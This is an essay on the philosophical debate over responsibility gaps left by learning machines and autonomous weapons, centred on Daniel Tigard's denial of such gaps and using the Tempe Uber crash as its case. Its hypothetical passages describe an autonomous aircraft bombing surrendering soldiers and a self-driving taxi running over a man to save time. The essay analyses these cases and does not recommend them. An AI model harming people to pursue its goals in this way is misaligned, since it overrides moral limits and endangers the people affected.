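# The techno-responsibility gap and Daniel Tigard's denial that autonomous systems create it

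## Why learning machines seem to leave no one responsible

In the philosophy of technology, a responsibility gap is a harm for which it seems someone should answer, although no one can fairly be held responsible. Andreas Matthias gave the term this meaning in *The responsibility gap* (2004), applying it to harms from machines that learn. Robert Sparrow used a similar argument against autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). In the debate that followed, Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020) treats responsibility as several practices rather than one and flatly denies that the technology creates a gap.

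A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, illustrates the problem. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she crossed a road outside a crosswalk. Uber had installed its own experimental driving system in the car, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The system could not determine whether Herzberg was a pedestrian, a vehicle or a bicycle, and its designers had not accounted for jaywalkers, as WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* reports. It classified her as a bicycle moving into the car's path only 1.2 seconds before the crash, too late to brake.

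There was plenty of human fault in Tempe. The safety board named the backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, whose phone had distracted her throughout the trip, as the probable cause, and Laing noted in The Detroit News that it also listed shortcomings at Uber. Vasquez later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation, according to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023). So the actual case is not a clear responsibility gap. But in a hypothetical version, Vasquez is watching the road and has no time to react; Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether anyone in her position could reasonably respond instantly. Uber's engineers have also tested the car with due care, and the fatal misreading comes from something the software learned on the road after they deployed it. Herzberg still dies, and a human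 driver who made the same error might well have to answer for it, but Vasquez and the engineers each have a decent excuse.

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, found no exact definition of responsibility gaps in the literature and proposed one. A gap exists when a "merely minimal agent" (something that can form beliefs, decide and act, but cannot be responsible) does something that no one is responsible for, but that a human would be responsible for if they had done it. Because the definition requires an agent, it excludes floods and landslides, though Himmelreich admits that it includes animals.

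The two excuses in the altered Tempe case correspond to two conditions that philosophers commonly place on responsibility. The control condition requires that the agent had enough control over what happened, and the epistemic condition requires that the agent knew, or could have foreseen, what would happen. Matthias combines them by holding that a person has the relevant kind of control only if they know the particular facts and are free to choose among alternatives in light of them.

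Others may ask a responsible person to explain her intentions and beliefs, and they may also have feelings about what she did. P. F. Strawson called these feelings the reactive attitudes. They include resentment, indignation, gratitude and other responses through which people hold one another responsible, and they are a large part of why the gap looks troubling. An insurer could compensate Herzberg's family even if no one had found a person it would be fair to resent. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, argue that the significance of these attitudes is one of the main unresolved questions in the debate.

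### Matthias on machines that learn

In steps, Matthias's argument is roughly this:

1. It is just to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if that person had enough control over it and could foresee it.
2. The makers and operators of learning machines lack that control and foresight for a growing class of the things those machines do.
3. The machine itself cannot be responsible.
4. Giving up such machines is not a realistic option.
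5. So there are, and will go on being, harms for which no one can justly bear the responsibility.

Matthias doesn't really argue for the third step, and seems to assume that nobody will blame an elevator. A gap can open on any given day without the fourth step. But the fourth step rules out the obvious way to avoid the gap, and a good deal depends on it.

The argument depends mostly on its second step, and the case for that step starts with ordinary machines. On Matthias's account, an operating manual specifies what a device will do in normal use, and so transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator. Whoever switches the device on accepts responsibility for what it does within those limits. If it does something else, it has a flaw, and the manufacturer is responsible. The manual need not be written down. Everybody knows how a candle works, so a man who burns his house down with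 one is to blame, but if the candle explodes, the company that made it is to blame.

Learning upsets this division. One of Matthias's examples is a Mars rover that stores video images of the ground it has crossed, each with an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and uses them to pick its route. The rover falls into a hole. The operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the algorithm was appropriate and correctly implemented, and that the rover's choice depended on data it gathered after landing. In another example, an elevator that adapts to the traffic in a tower leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, at considerable financial cost. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the algorithm will eventually converge on the shortest overall waiting time, but still be unable to predict what the elevator will do on a particular afternoon.

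This is not a defect that can be blamed on the manufacturer, because errors are part of how the machine learns. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions, registers the results and adjusts itself. In Matthias's examples, it does so in the building where people are waiting for it. Some of the trials will go badly, and an engineer who eliminated every such error would eliminate the learning too. An operator could not have read about these errors in the manual. Statistics do not help either, in Matthias's view, because knowing that 97% of elevators run within 1% of their best performance does not guarantee how a particular one will perform.

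Matthias also describes an ordinary remote-controlled rover that is lost in a sandstorm because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. He says that nobody is responsible for that loss and that society simply absorbs the cost, so it is not obvious why losing the learning rover should be more disturbing. The difference seems to be scale. Society can tolerate the occasional accident, but Matthias expects people to depend more and more on machines whose mistakes nobody controls, until the exceptions threaten the consistency of the moral framework and the basis of liability law.

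### Sparrow on weapons that choose their targets

In Sparrow's central case, an aircraft directed by an artificial intelligence bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and made clear that they want to surrender. The bombing is not the result of a malfunction or a targeting error. The machine has reasons for it, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources or that the bombing would frighten onlookers. A human who did this would face a war-crimes charge, and the case raises the question of whom a court should try when a machine does it.

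The programmers would be at fault if they had been negligent. But they may have warned the buyers that the system could attack the wrong targets, in which case whoever sends it into battle takes on the risk. More importantly for Sparrow, an autonomous system can by its nature make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them for these choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

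The commanding officer is the harder case. An officer who orders an artillery barrage accepts that some shells will land off target, and is responsible for the deaths that result. Sparrow grants that the comparison with artillery may be close enough if a weapon's autonomy amounts only to unpredictability. This is a large concession, since Matthias relied mostly on unpredictability. For Sparrow, the gap arises when the weapon chooses its own targets and the officer's orders influence what it does without determining it. On this view, an army that punishes the officer is punishing someone for a decision the officer did not make.

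Sparrow also argues, as Matthias does not, that the machine itself cannot be responsible. He holds that a responsible agent must be a proper object of punishment, and that punishment requires the capacity to suffer. The machine's suffering would have to be serious enough that people who punished it and then found it innocent would feel they had done it a grave wrong. No weapon in use or planned at the time came close to meeting this condition. A machine that met it would be a moral person, so there would be little point in sending it to die in place of a soldier.

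Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are too young to be responsible for killing but have enough will that the adults who command them do not control them. He thinks the weapons will come to be in the same position and remain there for the foreseeable future. Requiring a human operator to approve each strike would avoid the problem for a while, but he expects the operator to be removed eventually because combat is fast and communication links are vulnerable.

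To show that using these weapons is wrong, Sparrow needs a further premise, that someone must be able to bear responsibility for the deaths that occur. He takes it from *jus in bello*, the part of just war theory that governs conduct within a war. He argues that killing people when nobody will answer for it treats them like vermin. Their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why it happened, and nobody could prosecute war crimes without identifiable culprits. Sparrow accepts that wars occasionally produce deaths for which nobody is to blame, but he objects to a weapon whose nature makes this the typical result, and he concludes that deploying one would be unethical.

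The two arguments share most of their steps but reach opposite conclusions. Matthias assumes the machines will stay in use and concludes that moral practice and the law must find a way to deal with the gap. Sparrow insists that a person must be responsible, at least in war, and therefore rejects the machines.

### The first replies

Many of the replies place responsibility on the person who put the machine to work. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) draw the opposite conclusion from the comparison with child soldiers. Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army in central Africa, and the adults who helped him arm abducted children are clearly responsible for the killings those children carried out. They argue that it is negligent to give a dangerous task to someone who is nearly but not quite competent to do it, like giving a learner driver the car keys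 and staying at home. Officers and politicians who send out nearly autonomous robots are negligent in the same way.

On Himmelreich's definition, a commander controls an outcome if there is some order such that, across all relevantly similar situations, the outcome occurs when the commander gives the order and does not occur otherwise. A commander who sends a drone to patrol a region and engage legitimate targets does not control whether it bombs this particular column, because in a similar situation it might have bombed another column or nothing. But the commander does control whether there is any risk of a bombing. Similarly, a killer who starts a machine that will kill one of two captives at random does not control which of them dies, but nobody would excuse him for that reason.

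The killer has wicked intentions, but the commander may not. Himmelreich therefore adds the case of a mountain rescue leader who sends rangers out to an injured climber, knowing the danger. The climber and a ranger die. The leader has to answer for the decision even if it was not blameworthy. It is also easy to foresee that a weapon will sometimes make mistakes. If this is right, Matthias was too quick to set statistics aside, because a deployer can know an error rate and choose to accept it.

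This reply seems right but incomplete. Himmelreich denies that the commander is responsible for the particular bombing, and someone can be answerable for a risk they were right to take. Simpson and Müller similarly concede that if engineers build a bridge to a proper standard and a once-in-300-years flood brings it down, the deaths are no one's fault. The reply works well for reckless deployers. Filler (2026) gives a recent version in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, arguing that anyone who authorises a system that nobody can reliably understand in its setting has disregarded the duty to minimise harm. But the reply doesn't show that a careful deployer with bad luck is responsible, and that was the case that made the altered Tempe crash puzzling.

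Matthias partly anticipated this reply. In a footnote, he allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for *selling* the elevator if the manual failed to advertise its dangers, but he calls this a different point and adds that there may have been no safe alternative to sell. The fourth premise matters here because if society has no real choice about using learning machines, it is hard to call their use culpable.

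Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, rejects that picture of technology. Engineers, funders, regulators and the public all push its development in different directions, and if uncontrollable machines come into use, it will be because people decided to build and accept them. Whether to accept an arrangement in which no human answers for those machines is a separate decision, and people could refuse. As precedents, Johnson points to strict liability, under which the law holds people responsible for outcomes they could not control, and to the professional duties of engineers. This argument is effective against any claim that the gap is inevitable, though Johnson allows that human choices could still produce one. It is less effective against the first premise. Matthias objected that it would be unjust to blame people for what they could not control, and strict liability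 can settle who pays without showing that such blame is just.

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, try to use consent to make it fair to hold an officer responsible. They concede to Sparrow that neither the programmers nor the machine can be responsible, and that it would be unfair to blame an officer only afterwards. But they argue that a person of high enough rank could sign a "blank check" beforehand, accepting blame and punishment, as well as any praise, for whatever the robots do as a condition of holding the office. A ship's captain already accepts something like this for the crew's conduct. On their view, the military should not deploy the robots if nobody is willing to sign.

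They describe this as scapegoating without the arbitrariness. It probably gives commanders a strong motive for caution, and it answers Sparrow's worry about unfair punishment. But agreeing to take the penalty for a killing may not make the signatory *blameworthy*, because it is not clear that the agreement makes the killing an expression of anything the signatory did or wanted. Relatives who ask why their son died will learn only who had promised to take the blame.

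Schulzke (2013) argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the existing military chain of command is enough, because it already distributes responsibility among decision makers at different levels and limits the autonomy of those below them. If armies use autonomous weapons as agents within that system, responsibility for what the weapons do falls to their creators and to their civilian and military superiors. This argument looks most convincing where commanders closely control the machines. The chain of command has no obvious counterpart in civilian life, whether for a family with a learning robot at home or for a pedestrian in Tempe.

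Two decades after his original paper, Matthias told The Irish Times that the gap was "widening into a responsibility abyss" as unpredictable systems spread through ordinary life (*This philosopher foresaw the biggest problem with AI*, September 2023). But he had also come to think that AI was not the main cause. He said people were already used to harms for which nobody answered, citing the tax affairs of multinationals and the makers of "forever chemicals".

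## Tigard's argument that there is no gap

Champagne and Tonkens wanted to bridge the responsibility gap, and Sparrow wanted to keep the weapons that would create it out of war. Tigard (2020) thinks the problem they were addressing doesn't exist. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, he divides earlier writers into pessimists, who call for a drastic cutback in AI systems or a complete moratorium on them, and optimists, who hope to bridge the gap and keep the systems. Both camps assume that autonomous technology causes a responsibility gap, which he calls a techno-responsibility gap, and he rejects that assumption. Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, also includes people who, unlike sceptics such as Tigard, accept that such gaps exist but see no need for much concern.

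Tigard's thesis is narrower than his title suggests, because he doesn't claim that someone is to blame every time a machine does harm. In a later paper, *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* (2021), he grants that very often nobody deserves punishment or anything like it for a technological harm. So he agrees with Matthias about quite a lot. They disagree about whether anything is missing when nobody deserves blame, and about how much of responsibility consists of blame.

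### The dilemma

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, reconstructs the negative half of Tigard's argument as a dilemma. Spelled out in steps, Danaher's version goes like this:

1. When a machine does harm, responsibility for it either traces back to some human or it does not.
2. If it does, that human is responsible, and there is no gap.
3. If it does not, and the machine is not a fitting target for blame either, then there is no fitting target at all.
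4. Without a fitting target, the demand that someone be responsible is unfounded.
5. Nothing is missing when an unfounded demand goes unmet.
6. So there is no gap in either case.

A fitting target is someone or something toward which a given response is appropriate. Fear fits a charging bull but not a harmless house spider, even if someone is frightened of it. Resentment fits a person who has shown too little regard for someone else, but not a landslide.

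The actual Tempe crash falls under the second step, because people were plainly at fault. Many optimists would agree with Tigard about cases like this. Danaher mentions Sven Nyholm, who compares people who use autonomous machines to supervisors, who can be responsible for what their subordinates do without controlling every movement. Nyholm would say that this comparison closes a gap, while Tigard would deny that the gap ever existed, so their disagreement is at least partly about words.

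In the altered crash, everyone has taken due care. If nobody is a fitting target, Tigard's argument implies that the crash resembles Matthias's example of an ordinary rover lost in a sandstorm. Nobody is responsible for the sandstorm, and nobody thinks that someone must be. Matthias thought that learning machines were different because there would be so many of these cases. But if the demand for a culprit is unfounded in one case, it is hard to see how a large number of such cases would justify it.

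Sparrow is harder to answer in this way, because he could drop the word "gap" and say that it is wrong to use a weapon when no one can fittingly be held responsible for its killings. The dilemma doesn't show that using such a weapon is acceptable.

The fourth and fifth steps are the most open to challenge. Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer defined responsibility gaps in *Technologically blurred accountability?* (2017), and *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) quotes part of their definition. They say there is a gap when it seems fitting to hold someone to account to a certain degree, but either there is no fitting candidate or the candidates are not accountable to that degree. If a gap requires only that blame seem fitting, then showing that blame is not fitting does not remove the gap. Some critics object that Tigard eliminates the gap only by definition.

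The second alternative in the definition raises a different problem, because responsibility can be partial. Perhaps one of the engineers in the altered case made a slightly hasty decision and deserves mild criticism, but far less than a death seems to warrant. The second step of the dilemma applies because a human is responsible for something, yet most of the original demand remains. Tigard could consistently reply that the remaining demand is also unfounded, but his argument would then depend even more on the fourth step.

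### Shoemaker's three senses of responsibility

The dilemma alone would offer Herzberg's family only the conclusion that they had been wrong to look for someone to blame. Tigard's positive argument is that responsibility includes much besides blame, and that people can adapt it to new kinds of entity. He relies on a distinction that David Shoemaker (2011) drew in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*. Shoemaker argued that T. M. Scanlon and philosophers influenced by him had treated two kinds of responsibility as one and neglected a third.

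An act or attitude is *attributable* to an agent if it expresses the agent's character or deepest commitments. An agent is *answerable* for an act if others can properly ask for the reasons behind it. Shoemaker's test is whether the agent could in principle say why they did it instead of something else. An agent is *accountable* for an act if others can properly blame, sanction or otherwise hold them to account for it. According to a review of Shoemaker's later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, attributability concerns an agent's character, answerability their judgment, and accountability their regard for others.

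One of Shoemaker's examples is the mother of a serial killer, who thinks her son is worthless but cannot stop caring about him. Her love reflects who she is, so it is attributable to her. But Shoemaker thinks there would be no point in demanding that she justify it, because she doesn't love him for reasons. If she also hid him from the police, she could say why she did that instead of turning him in, so she would be answerable for the decision. She would probably be accountable for it as well, since the families of his victims could reasonably resent her. A hiker who chooses a foolish route and endangers nobody else is answerable, because a friend can ask him what he was thinking, but he is not accountable, because he has not wronged anyone.

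Angela Smith (2012), in a reply also titled *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, denies that there are three kinds of moral responsibility. She points out that a mother who gave her son up for adoption at birth and never saw him again would presumably not feel the same unshakeable care for him. The love responds to a shared history, so it seems to rest on reasons, even if the mother would not endorse them. For Smith, answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility, and accountability is just answerability when the agent has violated an obligation to someone else. This is a natural way to describe the difference between the hiker and the mother who hides her son.

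Smith admits that she sees no way to settle the disagreement about cases like the mother's, but it matters for Tigard's view. If there are three kinds of responsibility, a machine that fails the conditions for one might still meet some version of another. If Smith is right that responsibility always means answering for one's judgments, a machine that cannot do this is not responsible in any sense. The people around it would still be answerable for their own judgments, so a good part of Tigard's view could still be right, but not the part about machines.

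Shoemaker developed his theory for people at the margins of responsibility, who may be open to some responses but not others. For instance, someone with an unusual psychology might be answerable without being accountable. Tigard takes the same approach to machines. In *Artificial Agents in Natural Moral Communities* (2021), he acknowledges that this departs from Shoemaker's subject and accepts responsibility for any distortions of the theory.

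### The three senses and the altered Tempe crash

Attributability gives the simplest result, since Tigard finds it implausible, at least intuitively, that a machine's behaviour could express an underlying character. If he is right, the car's fatal misreading of Herzberg reveals no commitments on the car's part, and it reveals little about the engineers, given how careful they were. So in this case attributability applies to neither the machine nor the people. In the actual crash it might apply to people, because the designers' failure to account for jaywalkers could reflect how much they cared about pedestrians.

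Answerability falls mostly to people, because Tigard accepts that a machine cannot give reasons in the human sense. If Herzberg's family ask why the car misidentified her, the engineers can explain how they trained the system and why they thought it was ready for the road. They may be unable to explain this particular error, because learning systems are often opaque even to their designers. Tigard suggests building some devices to recognise demands for answers and respond to them, but he treats this as only an analogue of full human answerability.

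Tigard defends making demands of machines by arguing that people are not very good at meeting such demands either. Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, quote his remark that "fully functional adult human beings" also fail to give adequate reasons for what they do, for example because of implicit biases. A manager may sincerely say that she rejected an applicant for lack of experience when the applicant's name influenced her more. People still ask her for reasons. If being answerable required knowing one's real reasons, hardly anyone would be answerable.

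This seems right about the standard. Vallor and Vierkant reply that the philosophers Tigard cites on implicit bias see a problem in demanding answers from people who can't give good ones, and think the practice needs a justification. Being asked may also lead the manager to notice what she did and read the next application differently, whereas asking the car why it misread Herzberg has no such effect unless an engineer has built in a way for it to have one.

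Tigard concedes the most about accountability, where the altered crash looked most like a gap. He doesn't insist that Vasquez or the engineers deserve punishment. But he thinks there are often good reasons not to excuse people, and that someone can *take* responsibility for a harm without having been to blame for it. He has argued elsewhere that doctors should often do this after medical errors, and even after harms that nobody could have avoided. In the Tempe case, an engineer might apologise to the victim's family and accept the task of making sure the error does not happen again. Unlike the officer in Champagne and Tonkens's proposal, the engineer would not need to have signed anything beforehand.

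Tigard also compares autonomous systems to dogs, as do Köhler, Roughley and Sauer. A dog is not a responsible agent, and its owner can't predict every bite, but people still hold the owner accountable. The comparison is useful because the owner need not have met Matthias's two conditions, control and foresight, for the particular bite. At least sometimes, people seem to hold someone accountable even when those conditions aren't met.

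How much the comparison proves depends on how careful the owner was. Someone who lets a dog with a history of biting run loose in a playground is plainly at fault, like the reckless deployers Simpson and Müller had in mind. The careful engineers are more like an owner whose dog has never bitten anyone before, but breaks a sound leash and bites someone. Most people would still expect that owner to apologise, pay the medical bills and buy a stronger leash, but they would probably not think the owner a bad person or want them to suffer.

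For Tigard this is still a way of holding someone to account. Blame and sanctions often aim to improve future conduct, and people can use them for that purpose without first establishing that anyone deserves to suffer. Vallor and Vierkant report that he would extend this to the machines themselves by demanding that they do better. He calls responsibility "a dynamic enterprise" in which people deal with many kinds of individuals and hold them responsible in different ways.

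This is probably the most persuasive part of the positive argument. Matthias said that it would be unjust to hold people responsible for what they could not control. That is very plausible if holding them responsible means punishing them or thinking them wicked, but much less plausible if it means expecting an explanation, an apology and a safer car. The family's resentment may not be aimed at any of those things, though, and there Tigard has to rely on the dilemma and say that resentment has no fitting target in this case.

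### Holding the machine itself responsible

In *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, Tigard (2021) considers how far people could direct these practices at machines. He calls the "no gap" article, which came out first, a follow-up to this one. The usual approach is to list the capacities a moral agent needs and check whether a machine has them. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders had expanded the concept of agency so that some machines could count as moral agents. Tigard shares some of their conclusions, but he starts from the ways people hold others responsible and asks which could work on a machine. He draws a similar contrast with Johnson, who said that any responsibility gap depends on human choices. Johnson meant choices about designing the technology, while Tigard means choices about where to direct responsibility practices.

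Sanctions are the clearest case. Sparrow argued that nobody can punish a machine because it can't suffer. Tigard notes that people punish corporations with fines, even though a corporation is unlikely to respond as one would want a human wrongdoer to. A sanction can change how a learning system behaves next time, and Tigard connects this with proposals for machines to acquire moral behaviour from the bottom up, through experience. Matthias thought that nobody could control the machine because it learns, but on Tigard's approach, the same capacity makes it open to correction, unlike a candle or a landslide.

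Tigard acknowledges that an account of punishment based only on its results doesn't fully explain people's attitudes when they blame someone. It may also fail to separate wrongdoers from everyone else, since a sanction might improve the conduct of someone who had done nothing wrong. He expects sanctions to be less likely to work on an AI system that has surpassed humans in general intelligence, and refers to Nick Bostrom's discussion of controlling such systems through incentives. He also says that the mechanisms he describes differ from the robust kind of responsibility that people ascribe to one another.

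Given these limits, one might ask how holding a machine responsible differs from repairing it. A technician who recalibrates a thermostat changes what it will do next, but nobody would call that holding it morally responsible. Tigard's answer seems to lie in human attitudes and people's interactions with machines. He mentions research on systems that recognise human emotions, including Amazon's work on Alexa. If a device detected a user's anger and changed its behaviour in response, the interaction would be a little more like one between two people, although the device might not understand why the user was angry.

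Marc Champagne, one of the two philosophers who made the blank-check proposal, criticised the article, and Tigard wrote his clarification in response. The dispute is about what makes someone responsible. On one view, facts about the agent settle the matter, and people's reactions are right or wrong depending on whether they match those facts. On the other, responsibility comes from the reactions themselves and from the relationships in which people have them. Tigard says few theorists hold either view in its extreme form, and he draws on both, but he gives priority to the attitudes and practices.

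Champagne thought that the first view had been around too long to dislodge. Tigard considers this simply mistaken, because Strawson, who started from the reactive attitudes, has been enormously influential. Tigard also cites Champagne's remark that a person whom a jury has found guilty is guilty, and therefore was guilty, which sounds as if the verdict creates the guilt. This is rather weak support for Tigard, because juries sometimes convict innocent people, and that is unjust because the verdict did not make them guilty of the crime.

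Tigard also clarifies that AI systems are too unlike humans to be candidates for the responsibility that people ascribe to each other. He says responsibility belongs primarily to the human community, which he calls the natural moral community, even though it now contains artificial agents. He refers to a 2016 incident in which a mother said a security robot at a shopping centre in Stanford had injured her small son. She could have shouted at the robot, and its operators could have changed how it moved around children, but an apology from the robot would not have been worth much.

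The two halves of Tigard's case are somewhat in tension. The dilemma works best if there is a firm standard for when blame is fitting, because otherwise he could not call the demand for a culprit unfounded. The positive argument works best if people can adjust their practices to suit new entities. Shoemaker's theory offers a way to combine them, since it ties the kinds of responsibility to human sentiments. But *Responsibility from the Margins* describes these sentiments as shared across cultures and as persisting even when people judge that they shouldn't feel them. This gives Tigard his standard but leaves somewhat less room for people to adjust their practices. It also suggests that Herzberg's family, in the altered case, might agree with every step of the argument and still feel resentment, much as people can fear a spider they know is harmless.

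## Whether the three senses fit machines and the people behind them

Tigard conceded almost without argument that attributability does not apply to machines, because he found it implausible that a machine's behaviour could express a character. Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) argue in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* that some AI systems, either in use now or likely to exist soon, can be blameworthy in this sense, and if they are right, Tigard conceded too much.

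They start with two taxi drivers. Travis, a human, cares only about profit. He has learned that obeying traffic rules is usually profitable, except when nobody is watching. One night he finds a man lying in a narrow lane. Stopping or turning round would take time and his passengers aren't looking, so he runs the man over. Tesber, a self-driving taxi with the same goal, registers the same facts, draws the same conclusion and does the same thing. Travis is blameworthy because he is indifferent to morality, but Tesber may seem indifferent only in a metaphorical sense.

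Altehenger and colleagues think it is literally true. They adopt a theory from the philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, on which caring about something means desiring it intrinsically, not just as a means to something else. An agent is blameworthy for an act if an intrinsic desire for something bad, or the lack of an intrinsic desire for something good, explains the act. So Tesber must be capable of intrinsic desires and lack a relevant good one, such as a desire to avoid killing people, and that lack must explain what it did.

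Whether Tesber has desires depends on what desires are. If desiring something means being disposed to do whatever seems likely to bring it about, Tesber desires profit. Arpaly and Schroeder think that to desire something is to have a learning system that treats it as a reward. On their theory, a man learning to dance wants his partner to smile if her smile reinforces the step he has just taken. Reinforcement learning in machines works in much the same way, so on this theory some machines already have desires. Machine desires are more doubtful on a theory that ties desires to feelings, but Altehenger and colleagues consider even that question open because nobody has settled which physical or functional properties feelings depend on.

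The lack of a desire explains an act only if having the desire would have made a difference in circumstances fairly close to the actual ones. A lack of rain can explain why crops failed, but the failure of aliens to bring eternal life to every creature on Earth can't, even though the crops would have survived if they had. Tesber meets this condition because a programmer could easily have given it a desire to avoid killing, and it would then have stopped. A dog or a toddler doesn't meet it, because biology rules out such a sophisticated desire.

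Hakli and Mäkelä object that engineers give robots their goals, so a robot is like a person manipulated into wrongdoing. Altehenger and colleagues reply that Travis would still be ruthless if evil neuroscientists had made him that way, although it might then be unfair to punish him. This is a good reply, but it works because they mean so little by blame. Blaming Tesber in their sense means judging it ruthless and disapproving of what it did. Nobody has to resent Tesber, and Tesber need not deserve punishment or owe anyone an explanation.

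Tigard can't simply add this argument to his own. Shoemaker, whose theory he uses, understands caring as a disposition to have certain emotions, and Altehenger and colleagues don't claim that machines have such emotions. Tollon (2022), in *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes*, applies Shoemaker's theory and reaches the opposite conclusion, that current AI systems care about nothing and any values they stand for come from the people who designed and deployed them.

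The argument also doesn't help much with the altered Tempe crash. Tesber recognised a man in the road and drove on, whereas the Uber car misread what was in front of it, so giving it a desire to avoid killing people might have made no difference. The argument better fits Sparrow's aircraft, which bombs soldiers *because* guarding prisoners would be a burden. And if Tesber is blameworthy partly because its programmers could so easily have given it other desires, we have at least as much reason to disapprove of whoever built a taxi that wants only money.

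### Decisions that no person owns

Many AI systems advise people, who then make the decision. Zeiser (2024), in *Owning Decisions*, argues that a gap in attributability can arise even in these cases, which seem easy for Tigard because a human always approves the decision.

In Zeiser's main example, Susan is a recruiter with one job to offer and many applicants. If she read every application herself, her choice would reflect what she values. She wants a diverse workforce, sometimes puts team spirit or specialist skills first, and is wary of workaholics. But she is short of time, so she uses a system that ranks the applicants and recommends a few. She knows roughly how it works, but not how it weighs experience against education or how it treats a stated commitment to diversity. If she follows its advice, the decision is less hers than if she had read every application herself.

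For Zeiser, an attributability gap occurs when a tool presupposes values that significantly influence a decision and the person deciding has not endorsed them. The gap remains even if Susan's values happen to match the tool's. The same problem can arise for a judge who reads a risk score or a doctor who reads a suggested diagnosis. It also bears on the EU's data protection law, which gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. A human signature may satisfy the wording of such a rule without providing the human judgement people wanted.

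Zeiser considers three remedies:

- Designers could make the tool's values clear enough for users to endorse or reject them. Current methods help only a little. A heat map shows which part of an image influenced the output, but not whether it was reasonable to look there.
- Users could adjust the tool to their own values. This is hard when a system learns from other people's choices, as with one that recommends breast cancer treatments by predicting what physicians would decide. A doctor can't easily tell which values those physicians had.
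- The tool could supply facts and leave the decision to the user. A system might say that a mole is potentially cancerous, and leave doctor and patient to decide whether to remove it, watch it or do nothing. But its developers have already made value judgements about what data to collect and what counts as fair.

Nobody personally makes every value judgement behind a decision. A doctor who relies on a published study also relies on the scientists' judgement about how to gather evidence. Zeiser accepts this and concludes that attributability comes in degrees, and that how much a gap matters depends on the decision.

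Tigard could reply that Susan's choice to use the tool is fully her own and that her employer can still answer for the result. Both points seem true, but they don't remove the gap. A manager can take the blame for an employee's decision without having made it, so accountability can be complete while attributability is missing. Separating the senses of responsibility gives Tigard more places to find it, but it also helps his critics, because there are more places where it can be missing. His dilemma doesn't help much here either, because if the employer promised that a person would decide, a rejected applicant's demand is well founded.

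### Asking machines for answers

Tigard is mainly interested in answerability. In his paper on technological answerability, he takes up what Danaher calls the severance problem. Danaher argues that a flourishing life requires a significant connection between what people do and what happens to them, and that automation cuts this connection. Tigard thinks this also happens in small ways, whenever a device does something and its user can't find out why.

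The answerable devices he proposes as a remedy need not give full technical explanations. If a music app plays an unfamiliar band, it would be enough for the listener to learn that she had liked similar music before, or that a record label had paid to reach listeners like her. If a robotic assistant dims an old woman's lights, she could ask why, and it might reply that she sleeps better when the lights go down at seven.

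Tigard models this on Michael McKenna's theory of responsibility as a conversation, in which someone acts, the person affected objects, and the agent responds with an excuse, a justification or a simple acknowledgement. For example, a man whose friend asks why he chews with his mouth open does better to apologise and mention his cold than to explain that he needs to breathe.

Tigard doesn't want to excuse the developers, but he sees a reason not to put all such questions to them, even though that would be simpler. He points out that people live with the devices and not with their makers, and he thinks something is lost when a stand-in answers for the one who acted. He says there may be reason to build some answerable machines, but he doesn't say that companies should. He worries that such machines could deceive people, so he allows for rules that would keep a machine's answers recognisably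 different from a human's.

These examples are persuasive partly because little is at stake. Tollon observes that such answers might satisfy people psychologically without being satisfactory in terms of moral responsibility, and that companies could use them to gloss over ethical problems. Tollon also separates explanations from justifications. A system's records may show what led to an output, but whether the output was acceptable depends on standards outside the system. If the car in Tempe could have provided Herzberg's family with an explanation that it had mistaken her for a bicycle, that would have been worth knowing, but they would still have needed a person to tell them whether the car should have been on the road.

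### The vulnerability gap

Vallor and Vierkant support answerable machines too, and they go further than Tigard in rejecting Matthias's diagnosis. They cite experiments in which subliminal images of a national flag made people more likely to vote for centrist parties, and work suggesting that hunger and tiredness affect choices without people noticing. They admit that researchers dispute how well such findings replicate. But they argue that if poor self-knowledge and weak control were enough to create a responsibility gap, there would be gaps throughout ordinary life, so poor self-knowledge and weak control can't be what is distinctive about machines.

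Vallor and Vierkant object that Tigard describes flexible practices without saying what justifies them. Their own justification comes from the philosophers Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer, who think that holding people responsible helps to make them responsible. On this view, being a responsible agent is a skill, like mountain biking, and people need others' reactions to keep it up. Blame can therefore be justified even when someone had little insight into what they were doing, as long as it helps them do better.

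Vallor and Vierkant would accept new practices for AI systems on the same condition, and Tigard could probably agree. But reactions like resentment only improve people who are open to them. Someone who has done harm risks shame, guilt and exclusion, which gives the victim's anger some force. A machine risks none of these, and although the people who build and run it could, the work is usually spread over so many of them that no one is in a position to feel the anger and act on it. Vallor and Vierkant call this the vulnerability gap.

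They illustrate it with two misdiagnoses that each leave a patient permanently disabled. In one, a clinician misses the correct diagnosis and can't explain why, even in hindsight. She had the symptoms and lab results but judged wrongly. She may not be to blame, but she and the patient both know that she must answer for the error. Her reputation and livelihood are at risk. The patient's sense of betrayal may make her more careful with similar cases, or more willing to check her guesses with a colleague.

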